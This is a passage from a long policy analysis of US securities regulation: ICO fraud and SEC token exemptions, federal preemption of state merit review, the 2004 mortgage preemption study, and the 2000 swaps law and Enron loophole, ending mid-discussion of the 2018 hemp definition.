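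A more pointed version of this argument is that founders used speed to get around regulators. A federal agency usually takes 18 to 24 months to draft a rule, collect comments and adopt it. A founder with some code, a social media account and a way to accept cryptocurrency can raise money around the world in days. Once enough people hold the product, a regulator can't shut it down without hurting them, so founders have a strong reason to grow before seeking approval. Those who succeed also show other founders that this approach works.

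The dates fit the first half of this argument. If the SEC had started writing a token rule the day after the DAO Report, it would probably have finished between January and July 2019. By then, Form D notices for token sales had fallen to a third of their peak.

The rest of the argument is less convincing. Growing too big to shut down makes sense for a company like Telegram, but a scammer wants to collect the money and disappear. Even Telegram's 300 million users did not stop a judge from blocking its tokens. And nobody has shown that sellers hurried because of the SEC, since competition and a rising market gave them reason enough.

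If speed is the problem, though, faster enforcement solves only part of it. It works well against plain fraud but badly against new products whose legal status is unclear, because a quick lawsuit can punish an honest mistake. A possible middle course is a standing rule that automatically imposes temporary disclosure duties once the money flowing through a new channel passes a set amount. The SEC would then choose the amount and the duties before the rush, when it has time to think.

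### The case for a token safe harbor

Peirce suggested a different solution in February 2020 and revised it in April 2021. It would give developers a grace period to sell tokens widely without registering, as long as they met certain conditions. When the grace period ended, their tokens might fall outside securities law if the network worked or no longer depended on one person or group to run it.

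The SAFT was a contract meant to get around the older exemptions' limits on buyers and resale, which a safe harbor would have removed openly. In October 2021 Patrick McHenry, who had sponsored the crowdfunding bill ten years earlier, introduced a bill that, according to Guseva, essentially replicated Peirce's proposal.

Grennan (2026), in *FinTech Regulation in the United States*, also favors safe harbors, but ones that expire. Grennan argues that policymakers who overlook how token sales help build a platform can move toward banning them because preventing fraud looks too expensive.

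The main difficulty is deciding when a network no longer depends on its founders. Even some companies that wanted lighter rules objected to this test, including Ripple, which told the SEC that decentralization was a matter of degree and that relying on it would create "intolerable uncertainty". Supporters also assumed that token buyers need different information from shareholders. Broadridge, a financial services company, surveyed 2,000 people who said they invested in crypto assets, and they ranked traditional facts about risk, finances and management above details of a token's design or its network's activity. Broadridge concluded that these investors did not realize what else mattered, but it is at least as reasonable to think they wanted to know who was receiving their money.

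A safe harbor's effect on fraud would have depended on whether anyone checked the disclosures. In the ICO market, the information issuers volunteered was of little use in telling honest projects from fraudulent ones. A safe harbor would have made it easier for sellers to be honest, and buyers might in time have learned to avoid sellers who did not use it. But dishonest sellers could also have used it by filing false disclosures.

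### The SEC changes course

In January 2025 the SEC's acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a Crypto Task Force, and President Trump ordered a working group to propose federal rules for digital assets. That July the working group recommended a new exemption for token sales and a time-limited safe harbor.

In March 2026 the SEC issued an interpretation that sorts crypto assets into five categories. Digital securities are securities, while digital commodities, digital collectibles and digital tools are not securities in themselves. Stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, may or may not be securities. A token that is not a security can still be part of an investment contract if the seller promises work that buyers expect to profit from.

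In its interpretation, the SEC accepts part of the theory behind the SAFT, since a token can leave securities law once the promised work is done. But the investment contract continues after the token is delivered and passes to each new buyer until the seller has kept its promises, or until buyers can no longer reasonably expect it to. An investor who resold tokens on the day of delivery, while the developers still had promises to keep, would be selling securities. On that point the SEC is closer to Judge Castel than to the SAFT theory.

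The SEC built on this in August 2026 with the proposed Regulation Crypto Assets. Paul Hastings (2026) notes that its chairman, Paul Atkins, credited Peirce with much of the groundwork. The SEC fact sheet sets out three main routes:

- A startup exemption would let an issuer raise up to $5 million, once, over as long as four years. It would file public notices at the start and end and give buyers a written description of the project, but no financial statements.
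- A fundraising exemption, based partly on Regulation A, would allow up to $20 million or $75 million a year, depending on the tier. Issuers would publish financial statements, audited for the higher tier, and keep reporting afterward.
- A safe harbor would let an issuer certify that its investment contract has ended, because it has finished or permanently stopped the work it promised and is making no new promises. It would have to publish its reasoning.

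The SEC could challenge a certification, and the law against fraud would still apply (Fintech and Digital Assets, *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings*, 2026).

Under the proposal, Kik's $49.2 million public sale, taken on its own, would have fitted within the higher tier, and its buyers would have seen audited accounts. Telegram's $1.7 billion sale would have been far too large to qualify. A scam that took $40,000 would have fitted within the startup exemption, and its promoter could have truthfully told buyers that it had filed with the SEC, a claim Blockvest made falsely.

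The safe harbor treats stopping work much like finishing it. A developer who gives up could certify that the contract has ended, and the abandoned tokens would then trade outside securities law. Buyers could still sue over earlier lies, but they would lose the protections of securities law when they might want to know where the money went.

In its proposal, the SEC justifies the change with arguments much like those its critics made. It argues that the *Howey* test is hard to apply to tokens, that the existing exemptions do not suit them, and that some issuers may sell offshore, where American buyers have less protection. The regional data only weakly support the last concern. The agency's view changed along with its leadership, and the new policy is not in itself evidence that the old one caused fraud.

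The proposal was open for comment until October 20, 2026. At the end of August, a broader crypto bill, the CLARITY Act, was still pending in the Senate, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell report that Atkins supports the bill and considers legislation indispensable for lasting rules. A later commission could reverse an SEC rule.

In September 2026 the SEC put a narrower change into effect, allowing certain crypto projects to support trading in tokenized stocks for five years without registering as exchanges or dealers, according to Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading*. The exemption covers trading venues and the firms that supply them with liquidity, whereas the fraud of 2017 and 2018 was mostly in the first sale of tokens.

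### How much each explanation accounts for

The exemptions probably explain a small part of ICO fraud. They explain more of the ICO boom, because Rule 506(c) gave large token projects a quick way to raise money from wealthy investors, and their success attracted imitators. The estimates below are judgments, and confidence in each is rated separately from its size.

| Possible cause | Likely contribution to fraud | Confidence |
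|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters sold under an exemption, as Longfin did | Small | Fairly high |
| Lawful advertising made illegal offers look normal | Unknown, and limited mostly to American buyers | Low |
| Exempt sales fed the wider boom | Moderate at most, and indirect | Low |
| The SEC left the law unclear | Small for fraud, larger for failures to register | Moderate |
| The SEC acted late against known types of fraud | Probably larger than any of the above | Moderate |

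The exemptions can't explain why so much of the boom took place in Europe and Asia. Without the JOBS Act, most of the documented ICO frauds could have gone ahead in the same way, but Longfin would have needed a different route to Nasdaq.

The most useful data for helping to settle this would be the fraud rate among sellers who claimed an exemption, compared with similar sellers from the same months who did not. Phua and colleagues' sample is too small for that. It includes 77 ICOs with Form D notices, and since 1.9% of all their ICOs became reported scams, we would expect only one or two among the 77 if exempt sellers were no different. Guseva's 262 notices are more promising. About 20% of ICOs in the rest of the market showed signs of fraud, so if exempt sellers were no different, a search of court records and news reports should find about 52 suspicious cases. Finding 20 or 90 would suggest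 that exempt sellers did differ, provided that the researchers applied the same standard to both groups.

The effect on buyers' habits is harder to measure because Rule 506(c) took effect nationwide on the same day. State regulators could compare complaints about advertised private offerings other than tokens before and after September 2013 to see whether ordinary investment fraud also rose. Researchers could ask ICO victims whether they had seen lawful advertisements for private investments before they bought, and whether those advertisements made the token sale look safer. They could also check where victims lived, since an American rule is an unlikely cause of losses among people who never saw an American offering.

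## What changed when federal law displaced state securities review?

Very few token sellers used the federal exemptions, so token fraud is weak evidence on whether exempt sellers should have been excused from state review. Ordinary investments and mortgages provide better evidence. For a large group of securities, the 1996 Act left state officials with little role until a problem arose.

### What state officials checked before a sale

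Kansas passed the first broad state law on selling securities in 1911, requiring sellers to register their securities and get a license. Within two years 23 states had such laws, most of them modeled on the Kansas one, and by 1933 only one of the 48 states had none. Campbell (2016) recounts this history in *The Role of Blue Sky Laws After NSMIA and the JOBS Act*, which argues that state registration should end. The legal scholars Macey and Miller attribute the laws largely to rivalry between interest groups. They think nobody has proved the usual explanation, that fraud was widespread.

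Federal registration requires only honest disclosure, but most states also practiced merit review, in which officials judge whether an offering's terms are fair enough for it to be sold to the public. The SEC counted about 40 states that did this in 1997.

State officials conducting merit review today look for excessive fees, conflicts of interest, weak voting rights and boards without independent members, according to NASAA (2026), the association of state regulators. They may limit the share of their savings that buyers can put into an investment that is hard to sell. For bonds, some states compare the company's earnings with the fixed payments it owes. If a company earns $3 million a year but owes $4 million in interest, a state could refuse to let it borrow from the public even if it disclosed the problem frankly, whereas the SEC could not.

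States had already made their securities rules less burdensome before the 1996 Act. Under a model statute that about 40 jurisdictions adopted in some form, a company could send a state its federal filing, and both registrations could take effect at the same time. By 1996, 46 states exempted shares traded on the main stock markets, and about 30 had adopted some version of a uniform exemption for private offerings. For large listed companies, the Act mostly confirmed existing practice. It mattered more for mutual funds and for private sales under Rule 506, where states lost the power to add conditions.

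### What the 1996 Act took away and what it left

The bill that became the 1996 Act originally displaced state registration for almost everything except offerings made within a single state. Congress settled for the four groups of "covered securities". For those, the division of powers now looks like this:

| State power | Before 1996 | Covered securities since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Require registration before a sale | Yes | No |
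| Dictate what offering documents contain | Yes | No |
| Refuse an offering as unfair | Yes, in about 40 states | No |
| Demand a copy of the federal filing and a fee | Yes | Yes, except for exchange-listed securities |
| Suspend sales if the notice or fee is missing | Yes | Yes, where the state may require them |
| Investigate and prosecute fraud | Yes | Yes |

The last three rows come from the Act's savings clause, which preserves specific state powers. The clause also lets states act against brokers who break the law. A state can therefore stop the sale of a covered security because the seller failed to pay a fee, but not because the seller is likely to go bankrupt.

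Before federal law displaced state review, a company had to submit its documents to the state and could not sell securities until officials were satisfied. Under Rule 506, the state gets only the short Form D notice, often after sales have begun. If officials suspect fraud, they have to gather the evidence and prove it themselves, and by then the seller may have spent investors' money.

One of NASAA's two examples of what review before sale can achieve is United Development Funding, which sold shares in real estate funds that did not trade on an exchange. Between 2006 and 2014 the SEC registered several of its offerings, while Ohio's securities division declined to register them because it had found warning signs in the documents and accounts. The funds turned out to be a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. About 30,000 people across the country lost money,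 none of them Ohio residents. The Ohio division puts the total taken at $960 million.

In the other example, iCap, a real estate company in Washington State, applied to register an offering with both the SEC and the state. The SEC let the offering go ahead, but Washington rejected it after concluding that iCap could not make the payments it was promising. In February 2026 the state charged iCap with running a Ponzi scheme, which is still an allegation, and said the company had raised $250 million.

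NASAA chose these cases because state review worked in them. It does not count the frauds that state officials let through or the honest companies they turned away. iCap had allegedly relied on federal exemptions for earlier offerings, so the state could block the one it tried to register but had not reviewed the others. The state brought charges more than five years after iCap filed for registration in September 2020.

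### When the claimed exemption is false

The 1996 Act does not explicitly say whether a seller displaces state law just by claiming the Rule 506 exemption, or only if the offering actually meets the rule's requirements. The question arises, for example, when a seller claims the exemption and files Form D but has sold to people who did not qualify.

In *Temple v. Gorman* (2002), a federal district court in Florida held that federal law displaced state registration requirements even if the offering had failed to meet the rule's conditions. This gives companies certainty, because a small mistake does not expose them to registration claims in every state where they sold securities. But it lets a dishonest seller escape state registration by filling in a form.

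Other courts disagreed, holding that an offering must actually qualify for the federal exemption before federal law displaces state law. The Alabama Supreme Court took this position in *Buist v. Time Domain* (2005), followed by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in *Brown v. Earthboard Sports USA* (2007) and Minnesota's highest court in 2008. Their reading fits the statute better, because the statute covers securities sold in a transaction "that is exempt from registration", and a sale that breaks the exemption's conditions is not exempt. It also fits the Supreme Court's rule that a company claiming an exemption must prove that it qualifies.

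On this reading, Kik's private sale was never covered, because the judge found that it broke the conditions of Rule 506(c). Yet Kik had filed its notice on time and verified its private buyers. A state official who looked at the filing in September 2017 would have had no reason to think state registration applied. So even where courts take the stricter view, a state usually doesn't learn that it could have reviewed a sale until the sale is over.

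The reading still matters to victims. Someone who sues for fraud generally has to show that the seller misled them, whereas a registration claim depends mainly on whether the seller registered or had a valid exemption. If falsely claiming a federal exemption were enough to displace state law, buyers in a sham private offering would lose the claim that is easier to prove.

### What the states caught afterward

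During the JOBS Act debate, NASAA said that private offerings were among the most common sources of its members' cases. This is weaker evidence for the states' complaint than it seems, because Regulation D is one of the largest channels for raising money and would produce many cases even if its fraud rate were low. NASAA's members also have an interest in showing that the offerings they cannot review are dangerous.

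A fairer test would compare a rate, such as state fraud cases per thousand offerings, for Rule 506 before and after 1996, because a ranking for a single year can't show whether anything changed. The small-offering exemptions that stayed under state review, such as Rule 504, could be a comparison group. A rise in the fraud rate under Rule 506 relative to Rule 504 would point to the loss of review as the cause.

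State enforcement also helps screen offerings to a limited extent. Since 2013, certain state fraud orders have barred the people involved from using Rule 506. This keeps out some repeat offenders, but not people regulators haven't caught yet.

States were more active against token sellers than the SEC was, at least by number of cases. In 2018 American and Canadian regulators jointly started Operation Cryptosweep, which by August 2019 had led to 85 pending or completed enforcement actions and about 330 inquiries or investigations (NASAA 2025). The SEC had brought 23 ICO cases by the end of 2019. The counts are not directly comparable, because the sweep also covered other cryptocurrency investments and included Canadian provinces, and a state official's order takes much less work than a federal lawsuit. State regulators also ordered BitConnect to stop its coin offering, and a court later found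 fraud in the project.

The 1996 Act did little to limit the states' power over token sales. Most token sellers claimed no exemption, so their tokens were not covered securities, and any token that met a state's definition of a security had to be registered there. A state could charge a seller with failing to register, without having to prove that the seller had lied. But states could not review the sales beforehand, because the sellers never applied. Such review can stop only sellers who apply or who fear the consequences of not applying.

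Longfin, which did go through a federal process, is closer to a case where preemption might have mattered. But its shares later traded on Nasdaq, and 46 states had exempted such shares even before 1996. A state examiner would also have had to discover that the company's managers were really abroad, which the SEC's reviewers missed.

### Fifty regimes and small companies

Rutheford Campbell, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, has argued since the 1980s that state registration does more harm than good. In *The Insidious Remnants of State Rules Respecting Capital Formation*, he called the effect of the 1996 Act on raising capital "dismal". The Act freed mutual funds and listed companies from state registration, which they could have managed anyway, but left states in charge of Regulation A, Rule 504 and offerings within a single state. Small companies depend on those routes, so a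 business with a dozen employees could face more than 50 sets of rules while a large corporation faced one.

Campbell's best evidence is how rarely anyone used the simplified forms that states designed to answer this complaint. About 45 jurisdictions accept the Small Company Offering Registration, a standard filing for small offerings. In the late 1990s Iowa received four in three years and Indiana two in 32 months. Kansas did better, with 15, six and three in successive reporting periods. When Campbell updated the figures, there was almost nothing left to count:

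| Filings | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated among states, all regions | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Made directly, in nine sample states | 4 | 4 | 1 |

That is 18 filings in three years, in a country with more than five million businesses of fewer than 20 employees.

The figures are good evidence that coordination among states failed to attract companies. They are weaker evidence that state review kept companies from raising money, because a company of any size could avoid the states by using Rule 506. Campbell's list of exemptions that small companies need omits Rule 506, the one now used to raise most private money. The companies that still had trouble raising money were those whose likely investors were neither wealthy nor already known to the founders. The later advertising and crowdfunding rules were supposed to help them.

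None of this shows how much state review costs. The SEC wrote in its May 2026 proposal that it had no data to estimate the cost. NASAA answered with an Ohio report, based on companies' own filings, which put state expenses for the average unlisted fund at no more than 1% of the total offering. NASAA calls that negligible, though 1% of a $1 billion offering is $10 million. The funds in that report are also far larger than the companies Campbell has in mind. Because legal fees are partly fixed, they can take up a larger share of a small offering. A hypothetical $50,000 in state paperwork costs would be 5% of a $1 million offering but 0.005% of a $1 billion one.

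In *Reflections on Dual Regulation of Securities* (1984), Manning Warren, another law professor, argued for keeping both federal and state regulation. On this view, federal disclosure rules help investors who can read and use the information, while state officials can stop an unfair sale to investors who can't. State officials are also closer to small local offerings that a national agency has little time for. Warren's position holds even if some state rules aren't sensible, as long as state review adds something that disclosure does not.

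Campbell would keep state fraud laws and wants states to move their staff from registration to enforcement. The disagreement is mostly about quantities. Let *p* be the share of offerings that are fraudulent, *d* the share of those frauds that review stops, and *L* the average loss from each. Let *h* be the share of honest offerings that review wrongly blocks, *B* the value lost each time, and *c* the cost of review per offering. Review is worth having if

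*pdL* > (1 − *p*)*hB* + *c*

If *L* is $5 million, *d* is 25% and *c* is $50,000 (all invented figures), and we assume for simplicity that review blocks no honest offerings, then review saves $25,000 per offering when 2% of offerings are fraudulent, which is less than it costs, and $100,000 when 8% are, which is more. Campbell's arguments concern *c* and *h*, and Warren's concern *d*, but neither had good estimates of any of these. Whether review is worth its cost also probably differs between types of offering. A single rule for all fifty states and all securities therefore looks unattractive on either view, though sorting offerings by risk has costs too.

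### A measured comparison: mortgages

A change in banking law is a better measure of what happens when a federal agency displaces state rules. North Carolina passed a law against predatory mortgage lending in 1999, and other states followed with limits on abusive terms in high-cost loans. In early 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, ruled that such laws did not apply to national banks or the lending companies they owned. Lenders with other regulators still had to obey the state laws.

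Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White used this difference in *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (2012). They compared the change in defaults after 2004 among exempt lenders with the change among lenders still bound by state law, and looked at whether the gap was larger in states with strong laws. Simply comparing defaults before and after 2004 would have been misleading, because lending standards were falling everywhere and house prices later collapsed.

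As a hypothetical example, suppose that in states with strong laws, the default rate on exempt lenders' loans rises from 6% to 12%, while the rate on other lenders' loans rises from 8% to 11%. The crash affected both groups, so the 3-point rise among other lenders is an estimate of how much the exempt lenders' rate would have risen without preemption. The remaining 3 points are the estimated effect of preemption. If the same gap appeared in states that had no strong law to displace, the likely cause would be something other than preemption.

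The study found that after the ruling, exempt lenders' loans in states with strong laws became riskier and defaulted more than the comparison predicted, although the effect varied by type of loan. This supports the view that the state laws had restrained lenders and that federal supervision did not fully replace those laws.

John Dugan, who headed the OCC until 2010, objected that national banks and their subsidiaries had made only a minority of subprime loans and that the states supervised many of the worst lenders. That is a good reason not to blame preemption for the whole foreclosure crisis, but it doesn't address the study's narrower finding about the loans that exempt lenders did make.

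The comparison also assumes that the ruling did not affect lenders still bound by state law, but those lenders competed with national banks for the same borrowers. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, in *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019), found that national banks made more loans with prepayment penalties after the ruling. Where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors also turned to riskier terms that state law did not forbid. If so, preemption also worsened lending in the comparison group, and the method would tend to understate the total harm. Lenders might also have differed in ways that mattered only once the boom began, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

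The ruling resembles the loss of merit review more than the loss of fraud powers, because the state laws had regulated loan terms even when lenders described them honestly. But borrowers are not investors, and the ruling went further on enforcement. The 1996 Act expressly preserved state enforcement against fraud, whereas the OCC claimed that states could not enforce even the laws that still applied to national banks. The Supreme Court rejected most of that claim in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). In 2010, Congress narrowed the preemption itself and ended it for the banks' subsidiaries. The mortgage study is therefore evidence that displacing state limits on a product can do measurable harm, though the harm may not be as large for securities.

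### Who is a "qualified purchaser"?

Campbell complained in 2016 that the SEC would not use its power to displace more state law. In May 2026, the SEC proposed using that power to end state registration for all federally registered offerings. The 1996 Act left the agency to define "qualified purchaser", and the proposal would define it as anyone who is offered or buys a security in such an offering.

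Listed securities are already covered, so the change would affect unlisted ones. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, expects the largest savings to go to unlisted real estate funds and unlisted business development companies, which mainly lend to or invest in smaller companies. NASAA reports that unlisted business development companies open to the public held about $247 billion at the end of 2025 and that equivalent real estate funds held about $169 billion, with a few dozen issuers in each market. These funds are not the small businesses that Campbell worried about, but small companies whose shares trade outside the exchanges would also benefit, as Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Transformative Rule Changes To The Registered Offering Process* (2026) explains. The post, written by a securities lawyer, attributes unpredictable delays and high legal bills to merit review in several states.

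The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups argue in a joint letter that securities offered nationwide should have a single national framework. Fund sponsors also have a fairness argument, since private placements under Rule 506 already escape state review despite involving much less federal disclosure than registered funds (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). It is odd that the more transparent product is the one subject to state review. Removing state review from registered funds or restoring some of it for private placements could fix this, but the SEC proposes only the first.

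NASAA's most persuasive reply is that very few investments sold to the public rely on disclosure alone. Exchange-listed companies must follow rules on matters such as independent directors, voting rights and deals with insiders. Mutual funds face federal limits on borrowing and on transactions with their managers. State review provides comparable protections for unlisted offerings, and the SEC's proposal would not replace them. The SEC acknowledged that merit review may in some cases protect investors in ways its own review does not, but answered that states would keep their power to bring enforcement actions, as they did in 1996.

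Other parts of NASAA's case are less convincing. It cites a study in which 140 unlisted real estate funds underperformed listed ones by at least $59.2 billion, largely because of fees and conflicts of interest, and notes that such funds are the third most common type of security in customer complaints to the brokerage industry's regulator. But unlisted funds are the ones that states already review, so these figures could mean either that review does not stop the worst terms or that results would have been even worse without it. A comparison of investors in strict states with investors in lenient ones would be more useful.

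Federal reviewers are also poorly placed to take on more work. The SEC lost about 18% of its staff in its last fiscal year, and the division that reviews company filings lost 14%, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited by NASAA. One supervisor in that division reported a 20% cut in a team's target for reviews in 2025. The SEC reviews each reporting company at least once every three years, which may be too late for a buyer in a new fund.

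The legal dispute is over what "qualified" means. House and Senate committees wrote in 1996 that they meant sophisticated investors who did not need state protection. In 2001 the SEC read the Act the same way and proposed using the definition of an accredited investor, but it did not adopt the proposal. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, argues that the word limits the SEC's power, so the SEC cannot define it to include every buyer.

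A precedent supports the SEC. In 2015 it defined "qualified purchaser" to include every buyer in a Tier 2 offering under Regulation A, and in *Lindeen v. SEC* (2016) a federal appeals court upheld the rule against a challenge by state officials. That court deferred to the agency under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so NASAA thinks the decision protects only the Tier 2 rule. It also notes that Tier 2 limits how much some buyers can invest, which the new definition would not. A court may well agree with NASAA, though one has already upheld the SEC's reading, and Congress left the definition to the agency.

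Here the SEC is doing what the corporations did with the Sherman Act. If it succeeds, a phrase that Congress wrote for wealthy and sophisticated buyers would remove state review from offerings aimed at everyone else.

### Tokens and the wording of the next savings clause

The SEC's proposed Regulation Crypto Assets would extend the same approach to tokens. It would displace state registration for eligible resales as well as original sales, but leave states the power to pursue fraud, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026). Covering resales matters because the public bought into some token projects only when early investors sold.

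States and watchdog groups asked the SEC to withdraw the plan, while the crypto industry wanted higher limits on what exempt issuers could raise, according to Law360's *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Draws State Outcry, Industry Ideas*. In late November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen also urged the SEC to drop two crypto measures, which they said would weaken investor protection and open loopholes (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*).

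Losing state registration would matter more for tokens than it did for securities in 1996. In the 2017 boom, states could charge most sellers just for failing to register. If a seller met the conditions of the new exemptions, a state could no longer bring that charge and would have to prove fraud. In exchange, the seller would have filed something with more information for officials than most white papers contained. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether anyone reads the filings before investors lose their money.

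NASAA (2026) wants the savings clause in the CLARITY Act, the broader crypto bill before the Senate, to open by saying that "nothing in this Act shall prohibit or limit" state enforcement. It warns that vague wording would lead to years of litigation over what Congress meant. In an earlier letter about a related bill, NASAA argued that giving a federal agency exclusive jurisdiction would let fraudsters challenge the states' power to stop them. In the same letter, which FindKnowDo's *NASAA Opposes Federal Preemption in Proposed Digital Commodity Legislation* summarizes, NASAA blamed federal preemption in the 1970s for a rapid spread of illegitimate commodities markets. Congress gave states back a role in policing commodities fraud in 1978, four years after it had given a new federal agency exclusive jurisdiction over futures trading.

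## Have other early loosenings been used in ways their authors did not intend?

In 1978, Congress gave states back a role in policing commodities fraud, but in 2000 it passed a law that removed several state powers over financial contracts and kept out most federal regulators. Many people blame that law for part of the 2008 financial crisis. The 2018 legal definition of hemp, the 1996 law that protects websites from lawsuits, and the SEC's orders on exchange-traded funds also loosened rules early. Their results ranged from harmful to very successful.

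### Swaps between large institutions

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil, a currency or a bond. A swap is a common kind in which two parties exchange payments that change with such a price. An airline, for example, can use a swap to protect itself against a rise in fuel prices. Large firms usually make these contracts privately, or "over the counter". Futures contracts serve much the same purpose but trade on exchanges that a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), supervises.

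In the 1990s lawyers could not be sure that every private swap was legal. The CFTC exempted individually negotiated swaps in 1993, but standard contracts from a trade association soon made swaps more alike, according to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*. The more standard a swap became, the more it resembled a futures contract that belonged on an exchange.

Congress settled the matter with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. As Jickling (2008), in *The Enron Loophole*, explains, the Act sorted commodities into three groups:

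- Financial products, such as interest rates and currencies. Large parties could trade derivatives on these privately with very little CFTC oversight, as long as small investors could not take part.
- Farm products. Derivatives on these had to stay on regulated exchanges unless the CFTC made a specific exception, because Congress worried about price manipulation.
- Everything else, mainly metals and energy. Large parties could trade derivatives on these privately, and commercial firms could also trade them on electronic platforms, almost free of CFTC rules.

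The Act also stopped the SEC from regulating swaps, except to pursue fraud. It overrode state gambling laws and laws against "bucket shops", which took customers' bets on share prices without buying any shares. When prices moved sharply, a bucket shop would close and leave its customers with worthless tickets. New York made running a bucket shop a felony in 1909, and nearly all of them shut before the law took effect. Eric Dinallo (2008), then New York's insurance superintendent, argued in *Hearing to Review the Role of Credit Derivatives in the U.S. Economy* that the wording of the 1909 law exactly described some of the swaps that the 2000 Act protected.

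Supporters of the bill wanted to help businesses hedge. In *Treasury Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Joint Senate Committees*, Summers backed an earlier version because derivatives let businesses pass on unwanted risk and because legal uncertainty was sending trade abroad. But he warned that the broad exclusion from securities law could have unintended consequences, and asked for a tighter definition of "swap agreements".

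### From protection to betting

A credit default swap pays the buyer if a borrower, such as a company that has issued bonds, fails to pay. At first, bondholders bought these swaps as protection. Later, institutions that owned none of the borrower's bonds used them to bet on whether the borrower would default. Traders call these "naked" swaps.

Naked swaps remove the natural limit on how much sellers can owe. If a company has borrowed $100 million and only its bondholders can buy protection, the sellers owe at most $100 million when it defaults. If ten speculators each buy $100 million of protection as well, the sellers could owe another $1 billion. By 2008 some estimates put the market at $62 trillion, while Dinallo counted about $16 trillion of private debt that the swaps could have protected. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because many dealers had both bought and sold protection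 on the same borrower and could offset one contract against the other. But regulators could not tell by how much, since none had reliable data.

This use was partly foreseen. The Act covered credit default swaps from the start, and in the same year somebody asked New York's insurance department whether a swap that paid out regardless of any loss to the buyer counted as insurance. Whoever asked already had naked swaps in mind. The department said no, and the market then treated that answer as covering every credit default swap, although the department had ruled on only one kind.

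Brooksley Born recalls publicly warning about unregulated derivatives while chairing the CFTC from 1996 to 1999 (Born, 2013). Stout (2011) makes the strongest claim in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis*, that the crisis was a direct result of the Act and that Stout and others had foreseen it.

The insurer AIG, for example, sold swaps that protected buyers against losses on mortgage-related securities, without setting aside capital to cover them. The contracts required AIG to hand over more collateral if the swaps lost value or its credit rating fell. After a downgrade on September 15, 2008, AIG did not have enough cash or easily sold assets to provide the collateral, and the federal government rescued it. A swap seller in this position has to sell assets quickly, which lowers their prices and triggers more demands for collateral, both on that seller and on others.

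### How much blame the Act deserves

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to find out what had caused the crisis. The commission called the 2000 Act "a key turning point" and identified three ways in which private derivatives had contributed:

- Credit default swaps made investors more willing to buy securities backed by risky mortgages, which kept money flowing into those mortgages.
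- Swaps also let traders create securities that were simply bets on other mortgage securities, so a single bad mortgage could cause losses several times over.
- When AIG could not pay, nobody knew which other institutions its failure would bring down.

But the commission concluded that regulators had the power to act. The SEC could have made the big investment banks hold more capital, and the Federal Reserve could have set mortgage standards. The commission also thought the crisis could not have happened without the credit rating agencies.

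Wallison, a dissenting commissioner, accused the majority in *Dissenting Statement* of looking only for facts that fitted what it already believed about deregulation. Three other dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten essential causes in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, starting with a credit bubble that global flows of capital had helped to create. Wallison's complaint has some merit, since Born sat on the commission and was judging a law that bore out her own earlier warnings, but that does not make the findings about AIG wrong.

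The Act probably explains more of AIG's collapse than of the housing bubble. Even there, it is doubtful that regulators would have used the powers they lost. The CFTC had already chosen to exempt many swaps in 1993. New York's insurance department thought in 2008 that it had authority over swaps that protected actual bondholders, but it did not announce any plan to use that authority until a week after AIG's downgrade. The Act's clearest effect was on officials who later changed their minds, because they then needed Congress to change the law. (The federal ruling on mortgages in 2004 put state officials in a similar position.)

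Congress did so in 2010, ten years after the Act. The Dodd-Frank Act requires firms to report all private derivatives to central databases and makes key market information public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*.

### The Enron loophole

The energy exemption caused trouble earlier. People call it the "Enron loophole" after the energy company that pioneered private energy trading and built an electronic market for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, the regulators who advised Congress in 1999 wanted to deregulate financial contracts because these were harder to manipulate than contracts on physical commodities. That reasoning did not support an exemption for natural gas, which is a physical commodity.

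Enron collapsed in 2001, with only a minor effect on energy supplies and prices. The clearest abuse came from a hedge fund, Amaranth, which controlled about 40% of the natural gas contracts on the New York Mercantile Exchange (Nymex). When the CFTC-regulated exchange told the fund to cut its holdings, Amaranth moved its trading to an exempt electronic market (Hamilton, 2008). The fund failed in 2006, and a Senate subcommittee concluded the next year that its speculation had distorted gas prices.

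The CFTC had little chance of spotting this as it happened. An exempt market only had to tell the agency that it was operating and give basic information about its owners. By 2007 the largest one handled gas contracts with a face value of $2.7 trillion a year, comparable to Nymex. In October of that year, the CFTC concluded that the two were really a single market and that it could not monitor one properly without seeing the other.

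Congress responded in May 2008, in that year's Farm Bill. Any contract on an electronic market that helped to set prices elsewhere became subject to rules much like an exchange's, and large traders had to report their positions. To identify such contracts, the CFTC could look at four things:

- whether the contract settled at a regulated exchange's price
- whether traders could profit from price differences between the two markets
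- whether it traded in large enough volumes to move other prices
- whether other people used it as a reference price

These rules did not cover private contracts between two parties until the 2010 reform. Jickling thought the argument for covering electronic markets might also apply to private contracts, because the same traders could use both.

### A definition of hemp

Ten years later, another farm bill left a different gap in the law. Cannabis plants contain THC, which is intoxicating, and CBD, which is not. Hemp is a form of cannabis grown for fiber, grain and seed oil. The 2018 Farm Bill defined legal hemp as cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight. Delta-9 is the best-known form of THC.

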